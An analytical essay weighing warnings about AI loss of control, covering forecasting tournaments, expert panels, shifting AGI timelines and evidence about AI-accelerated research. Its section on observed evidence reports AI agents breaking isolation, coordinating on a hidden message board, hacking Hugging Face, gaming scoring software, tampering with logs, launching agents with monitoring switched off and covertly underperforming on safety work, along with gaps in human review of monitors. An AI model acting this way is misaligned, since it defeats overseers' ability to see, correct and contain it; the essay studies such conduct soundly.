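The institute tested these explanations in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

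At the start of the debate, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate itself contributed little to even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

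The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The best crux the two sides shared was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The worried group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

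Yet the institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That sounds as if evidence hardly matters, but a low average can hide large changes. The institute gives the example of a worried participant at 25% who sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%:

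0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Her present estimate already accounts for what she might learn, so the average must be 25%. But she would still change her mind dramatically if the unlikely event happened. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks a frightening demonstration is improbable would change their mind dramatically if one occurred.

Most cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its widely reported abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. A new record in mathematics would therefore have done less to narrow the disagreement among these 22 people than an incident in which AI agents escaped supervision.

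Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics thought that AI might need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond to the danger.

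The two groups differ much less in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable in that time, and the median worried participant gave 40%. The groups could therefore agree on some precautions, though a sceptic who expects centuries of warning has less reason to want them now.

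The study can't show how divided experts are in general, because the institute chose participants for their disagreement. It found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement. The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a bloodless takeover of the kind Christiano describes would not have counted. One reader who otherwise shared the worried group's estimates thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of any kind.

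The sceptics did not find their own numbers reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance, though the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% was well below both figures.

### Who was right about the questions that have resolved?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four concerned how well AI would do on tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025):

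| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

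On average, the experts gave what happened about 2.5 times the probability that the other group did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios for each one, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to get all four wrong. The evidence therefore probably favors the experts by a ratio much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

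The experts had no advantage outside AI. On average, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the difference between the best and worst groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

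Specialists expected faster progress than generalists did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed. Or people may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was more accurate. Four related results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

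Simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters. They did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters tend to assume that the world changes slowly, so they also did well on most topics, but this assumption hurt them on AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Participants did far better than educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile.

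More recent results are similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in the result, but he reports that his own forecasts were too slow. If Amodei's swarm also took up to three times as long as predicted, the six to 12 months in Amodei's warning could become three years.

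The tournament's results give some reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. But nobody can yet score their forecasts of whether people will lose control of AI, or whether everyone will die as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who did better on the 38 questions had higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero, so neither the worried participants nor the sceptics can claim that better forecasters agree with them.

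This test couldn't show whether 3% or 0.38% is more plausible, which is unsurprising because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The missing correlation is therefore not evidence that the two estimates are equally plausible. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

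### A panel that keeps answering

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The ninth wave took place between 19 May and 10 June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. It asked forecasters to assume either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

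| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is faster, the median estimate for the end of the century is five times as high. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster would become, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective laws first.

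These figures offer a rough way to value slower development. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, and q were the chance of rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 would be:

risk = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

At q = 50%, the risk is 6%. A law that reduced q to 40% would lower the risk to 5.2%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points, which would save more than six million lives on average at today's population. This assumes that slowing progress by law would be as safe as slow progress from other causes. It might be less safe, for example if the law merely moved development to a country with weaker safeguards. The figures also include the risk from deliberate misuse, not only from loss of control.

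The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters gave the highest estimate, so their low estimates of extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

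The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. The forecast describes what experts expect governments to do, and some of the experts may think such a restriction is a bad idea.

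### The dates that keep moving

Unlike these panels, the AI Futures Project is a handful of researchers, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who build models of AI progress and regularly publish the dates they forecast. In 2025 they became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027.

The AI 2027 forecasters have been unusually willing to grade themselves. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By then the forecasters expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone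 is reached when a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

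Their main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

A surprise that large means the model or the measurement was probably wrong. They mostly attributed the error to the model and kept only those of its simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The dates roughly agree, but several of the methods use Anthropic's figures or employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, so one misleading source could distort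 many of the results.

The measurement is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI's data on a similar measure showed only a small increase in the rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than such forecasts imply. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

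The AI Futures Project has thus been wrong in both directions, first expecting too much of 2025 and then being surprised in November 2026. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but a government that timed a law by the project's central date would have had to reschedule it repeatedly within a year.

### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They wrote in 2024, before the tournament's questions had resolved, but their argument doesn't depend on the results. They say that a forecaster needs past cases, a reliable theory or a good record to convince a sceptic, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these.

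Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of a reference class, meaning many similar drivers. Superintelligence has no comparable reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones should occur. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and nobody has equations like those of physics for predicting either. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the tournament's participants gave for their forecasts and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

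They think a forecaster's record can't reveal exaggerated fears of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two answer separate sets of questions with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with Brier scores, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common rule. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher probability.

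Those numbers are huge partly because the forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions concern rare events. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. If someone correctly gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened, so organisers could catch a habit of exaggerating small risks. They still couldn't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

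Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also warn that officials misread the numbers they use. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, but they think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. They would rather governments used forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

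They wrote that anyone who did use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because research had found that domain experts forecast less well. But the 2025 check found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups, and the experts did better on AI.

The best reply to their main argument is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 1%:

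break-even probability = $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%

A minister who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is implicitly treating the risk as below 1%. Stating that number would let other people challenge it. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and co-wrote *Roots of Disagreement*, so she has a professional interest in forecasts, but the point about the minister holds regardless.

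Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. As a reader commented beneath their essay, uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Their answer is that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This works well for measures that impose little burden, which need no precise forecast. But it rules out any measure that does more good than harm only if the danger is real, and excluding all such measures assumes that the danger is small. They can still reasonably insist that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom should have to make the case, but who bears the burden of proof doesn't affect how large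 the risk is.

Forecasts of catastrophe include a guess about how people will respond. Some of the worried participants in 2023 lowered their estimates because politicians had started to pay attention, and the sceptics' low estimates partly reflected their confidence that society would act. If governments then did nothing because the estimates were low, they would remove one of the reasons for those low estimates. It would be more useful for policy to ask a panel to estimate the risk both with and without a particular law.

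## What observed evidence supports or weakens the warnings?

Before 2026, warnings about loss of control rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. This year, AI agents from all the leading companies have acted outside their instructions in the real world, and an outside group has examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at one company. The warnings still go well beyond what anyone has observed.

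An AI system could escape human control only if three conditions held at once:

- *Capability*: it can get past safeguards and keep running while people try to stop it.
- *Tendency*: it acts against its instructions.
- *Opportunity*: it has the access it needs, and nobody stops it in time.

To escape, a model must be both able to leave its test environment and willing to disobey its developers. In May METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without the company's permission. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once the company is looking for it.

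### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems. It meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. Instead the agents shared a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They also gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

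OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August. It had not known that its agents were hacking Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page investigation. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI, which asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

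The paper reports that the agents took four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026).

The incident met all three conditions to some extent. The agents broke into a real company, they ignored the limits OpenAI had set, and OpenAI noticed too late to prevent the attack. But the agents did not keep running once OpenAI moved to contain them, so they showed only part of the capability needed for a lasting escape.

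Their apparent aim was a higher score. Christiano's argument about reinforcement learning predicts this kind of behaviour, so the incident is good evidence for that part of his case. It is much weaker evidence that agents will seek power or resist being switched off, which might help them score well but would go beyond what happened in this incident.

The incident also only partly fits Amodei's picture of a fanatically devoted collective. A reader of the report's LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed to one agent that called another's conduct malicious and refused to take part. One refusal among 1,200 agents is little reassurance, but it shows that they didn't all behave alike.

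Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say why the agents behaved as they did. METR says that to find out, independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). If a flaw in one test caused the behaviour, OpenAI can fix it, but if rewarding agents for high scores generally causes it, more capable agents will probably do the same thing elsewhere.

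### How common is this behaviour?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provides a rough estimate of how often agents disobey, which a single incident can't show. In 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across 10 runs. That is about 8% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%.

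The Institute's result shows that unsanctioned behaviour also occurs outside OpenAI's test environment. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary office work, because a cybersecurity test asks agents to break into things. It also isn't a rate of attempted escapes, because an action can break a test's rules without helping an agent escape.

Incidents at other companies provide similar evidence. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, list attacks on outside companies by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and interference with government websites by OpenAI agents. They call these events "bounded" loss of control, meaning the events could do great damage but people could still contain them. Under the stricter definition used here, they are serious malfunctions rather than loss of control.

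No one has shown that an AI system stayed beyond people's ability to bring it back under control. This is only partly reassuring, because companies don't always notice incidents promptly. A small group of agents could hide successfully and go unrecorded, although a botnet across the whole internet would be hard to miss.

The disclosures since October concern oversight more directly. OpenAI has reported that its agents launched other agents with the monitoring switched off, and it has published a separate report on models that covertly underperformed on safety research. Switching off monitoring is more serious than cheating on a test where people can see the cheating, because it prevents people from seeing what the agents do, whatever the reason for it.

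### Can people see what the agents are doing?

Companies test models for misalignment before relying on them, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, and standard tests failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's safety tests. Anthropic has more information about its model than anyone else, and the rating is consistent with the fact that no incident so far has caused a catastrophe. But if the standard tests can miss a model that somebody deliberately made misaligned, a good result on them is weak evidence that a model is safe, though it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

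Companies also watch agents at work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Other AI systems monitor them and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Such a low rate of human review is dangerous if the monitors have the same blind spots as the agents, though it isn't a failure in itself, since banks also let software screen most transactions. Apollo's Pistillo and colleagues note that airports test their screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images, while no AI company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Apollo tests monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has an interest in recommending more tests, but its figures come largely from the companies.

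An incident in September shows that present monitoring can detect a problem quickly but still be slow to stop it. An OpenAI agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A faster or more destructive agent could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

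People still decide which large models to train and release, which limits an agent's opportunity to corrupt its successors. Pistillo and colleagues forecast that companies will hand over these decisions too, because waiting for human approval slows research down. They also cite an experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway, but it is a reason to doubt that human approval always means a person made the decision.

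### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The warnings about timing depend on AI doing AI research, and there is now a good deal of data on this. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The share of research work that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At OpenAI, agents were working 5.7 workdays for each human workday.

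These figures measure how much work AI does, which is different from how much faster research goes. For that, the best source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Their headline finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is one of several possible numbers:

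| What the estimate measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff's own view of their productivity, compared with having no AI | About 12 times |
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Growth in Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
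| METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave METR estimates of the speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration.

METR considered the staff's answers, which came from informal polls on Slack, very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would gain much less than 12 times, because some of the work doesn't speed up. If s is the share of the work that AI accelerates and k is how many times faster that share becomes:

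overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.85 times faster. This result is close to METR's figure only by coincidence, since nobody knows what share of the work AI really speeds up. But the calculation shows how employees can feel an enormous change while their company's progress only doubles.

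METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, which is plausible. Its main reservation is that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

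Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from settling these questions themselves. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

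In the Opus 5.5 system card, published in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace, which is closer to METR's account than it seems. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public statement is consistent with 1.97, but readers would have learned more from the number.

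Anthropic's position has since shifted. In an early November filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card's statement about research pace was therefore a poor guide to the situation only six weeks later. This doesn't discredit the card's separate judgement that misalignment risk is low, since a company can speed up without its models becoming less obedient.

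METR (2026) concluded in a May review that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the company's staff survey and pointed out that AI could accelerate research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

Ramez Naam's objection that models do much worse on real work inside the laboratories than on benchmarks remains a good reason for caution. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. But his objection is mainly about how good the models are. METR estimated how fast they are improving, and that rate can double even while the models remain unreliable researchers.

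### Why progress might feed on itself

A doubled pace does not amount to an intelligence explosion, but Chan and colleagues make the most careful public argument that one could follow. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They start by supposing that AI can do all of AI research. They estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands.

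A huge workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because easy discoveries run out. Economists compare the two forces with a number called r, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

Here λ (lambda) describes how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, and β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. After full automation, better software also supplies more or better researchers. Chan and colleagues show that, ignoring other limits:

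growth rate of software quality = c × (software quality)^(λ − β)

The constant c only sets the starting pace. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their average λ is 1.40 and their average β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress about 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement from software alone. Nine doublings would take:

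4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

One claim is that AI progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is correct, but the inputs are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below 1 in two of them. If r were 0.73 and β were unchanged, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

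Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of r could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimate too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Economists have tested equations like these only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question.

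### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues concede four frictions, including diminishing returns and limits on computing power and data. Researchers have to test new ideas by running experiments. It's an open question whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but if they must, the limited evidence available suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Data from the internet won't support even the current pace past 2028. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.

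Some tasks may also resist automation and slow down everything else. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation could overcome this, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

The remaining obstacle is time. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the calculation above takes only about two weeks. Companies would therefore have to make most of the later improvements without training a new model from scratch, for example by repeatedly refining an existing one, and nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

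If the doublings above continued indefinitely, they would produce infinite progress after about 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows mathematically that growth can approach such a limit only if the time needed for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Progress could still become extremely fast without approaching such a limit, so the result counts against the most extreme scenarios but doesn't rule out a tenfold acceleration.

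In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for AI to keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues accept this but think that newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill then contributed to METR's November report. The doubled pace it found doesn't refute the July paper, because a company can speed up with AI's help while still depending on more chips and staff. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

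The 17 months also begin only once AI can do all the research, which hasn't happened. Anthropic reports that Claude doesn't do any measured part of the company's research fully autonomously. Chan and colleagues extend a recent trend to suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they call such extrapolations tentative. So a forecast of explosive progress depends on two extrapolations, one to full automation and another from there to a tenfold pace.

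### How much of each warning rests on data?

| Warning | What people have observed | What the speaker infers |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki: oversight is too weak to keep scaling at full speed for long | Escapes, disabled monitoring, tests that miss a misaligned model | That better methods won't arrive in time |
| Amodei: a swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months | Agents coordinating on an attack; similar incidents at other companies | That capability grows quickly, fixes fall short and the swarm survives attempts to remove it |
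| Christiano: a high risk of AI takeover within three years | Agents cheating for a higher score; roughly doubled progress at Anthropic | Full automation, sustained acceleration, and agents that turn on people and win |
| Hubinger and Coxon: about a 10% chance or more of extinction within ten years | The same incidents | Every step from those incidents to the death of everyone |

Pachocki's warning has the most direct support because it mainly concerns the weakness of current methods. Amodei extrapolates from behaviour already observed, but his scenario requires agents to become much better at surviving a determined effort to remove them. The evidence about how agents tend to behave makes his scenario more credible, but provides little support for his date.

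Christiano relies on data for his claim that training can produce disobedient agents, and now also for his claim that AI speeds up research. His three-year horizon depends on whether r stays above 1 and whether the frictions prove weak, and the available data don't yet settle either question. Even if research became ten times faster, it would remain unclear whether developers could still control the resulting AI, and the evidence from today's weaker agents is suggestive at best.

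The observations give almost no basis for choosing between Hubinger's figure for extinction and a much lower one. The incidents make it seem more likely that some future system will escape, but they don't show how such a system could kill everyone or whether people could stop it.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study said that evidence of AI copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown would worry them. An AI system that did both outside a test, and kept running after its developers tried to remove it, would be much stronger evidence for the warnings than anything observed so far.

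## How should a non-expert weigh experts who disagree?

The evidence from 2026 leaves room for well-informed people to disagree about loss of control, and most voters and legislators can't settle the matter by studying AI models themselves. But they can judge the people making the claims. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

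- *Arguments*: how well each expert supports her view and answers her rival.
- *Agreement*: how many other experts side with her.
- *Appraisals*: what other experts think of her competence, as shown by degrees and prizes, for example.
- *Interests*: whether she gains if people believe her.
- *Track record*: how often she has been right before.

Goldman thought these tests would often leave a novice in doubt. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more hopeful. She argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could tell whom to believe about global warming. Her criteria are expertise, honesty, responsible handling of criticism, and a consensus among experts who meet the first three. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field and then its leaders.

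Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus exists. AI scientists have no consensus on loss of control, so a citizen could follow her advice, but a legislature can't, because doing nothing is a decision to keep the present law in place.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing rival experts won't reliably give a novice a better-justified opinion. That may well be true of the AI dispute as a whole. But a warning combines several claims, and a novice can still use the tests to judge which deserve more trust.

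### Experts in what?

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the arguments but may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Nobody has yet shown expertise on AI takeover in the strong sense, since nobody has a record of correct answers about it. Both sides have plenty of experts in the weaker sense.

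The claims inside a warning also call for different knowledge:

| Claim | Relevant expertise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI will arrive soon | Building frontier models; forecasting | Whether people can control it |
| Control will fail | Studying how models misbehave; computer security | How much harm would follow |
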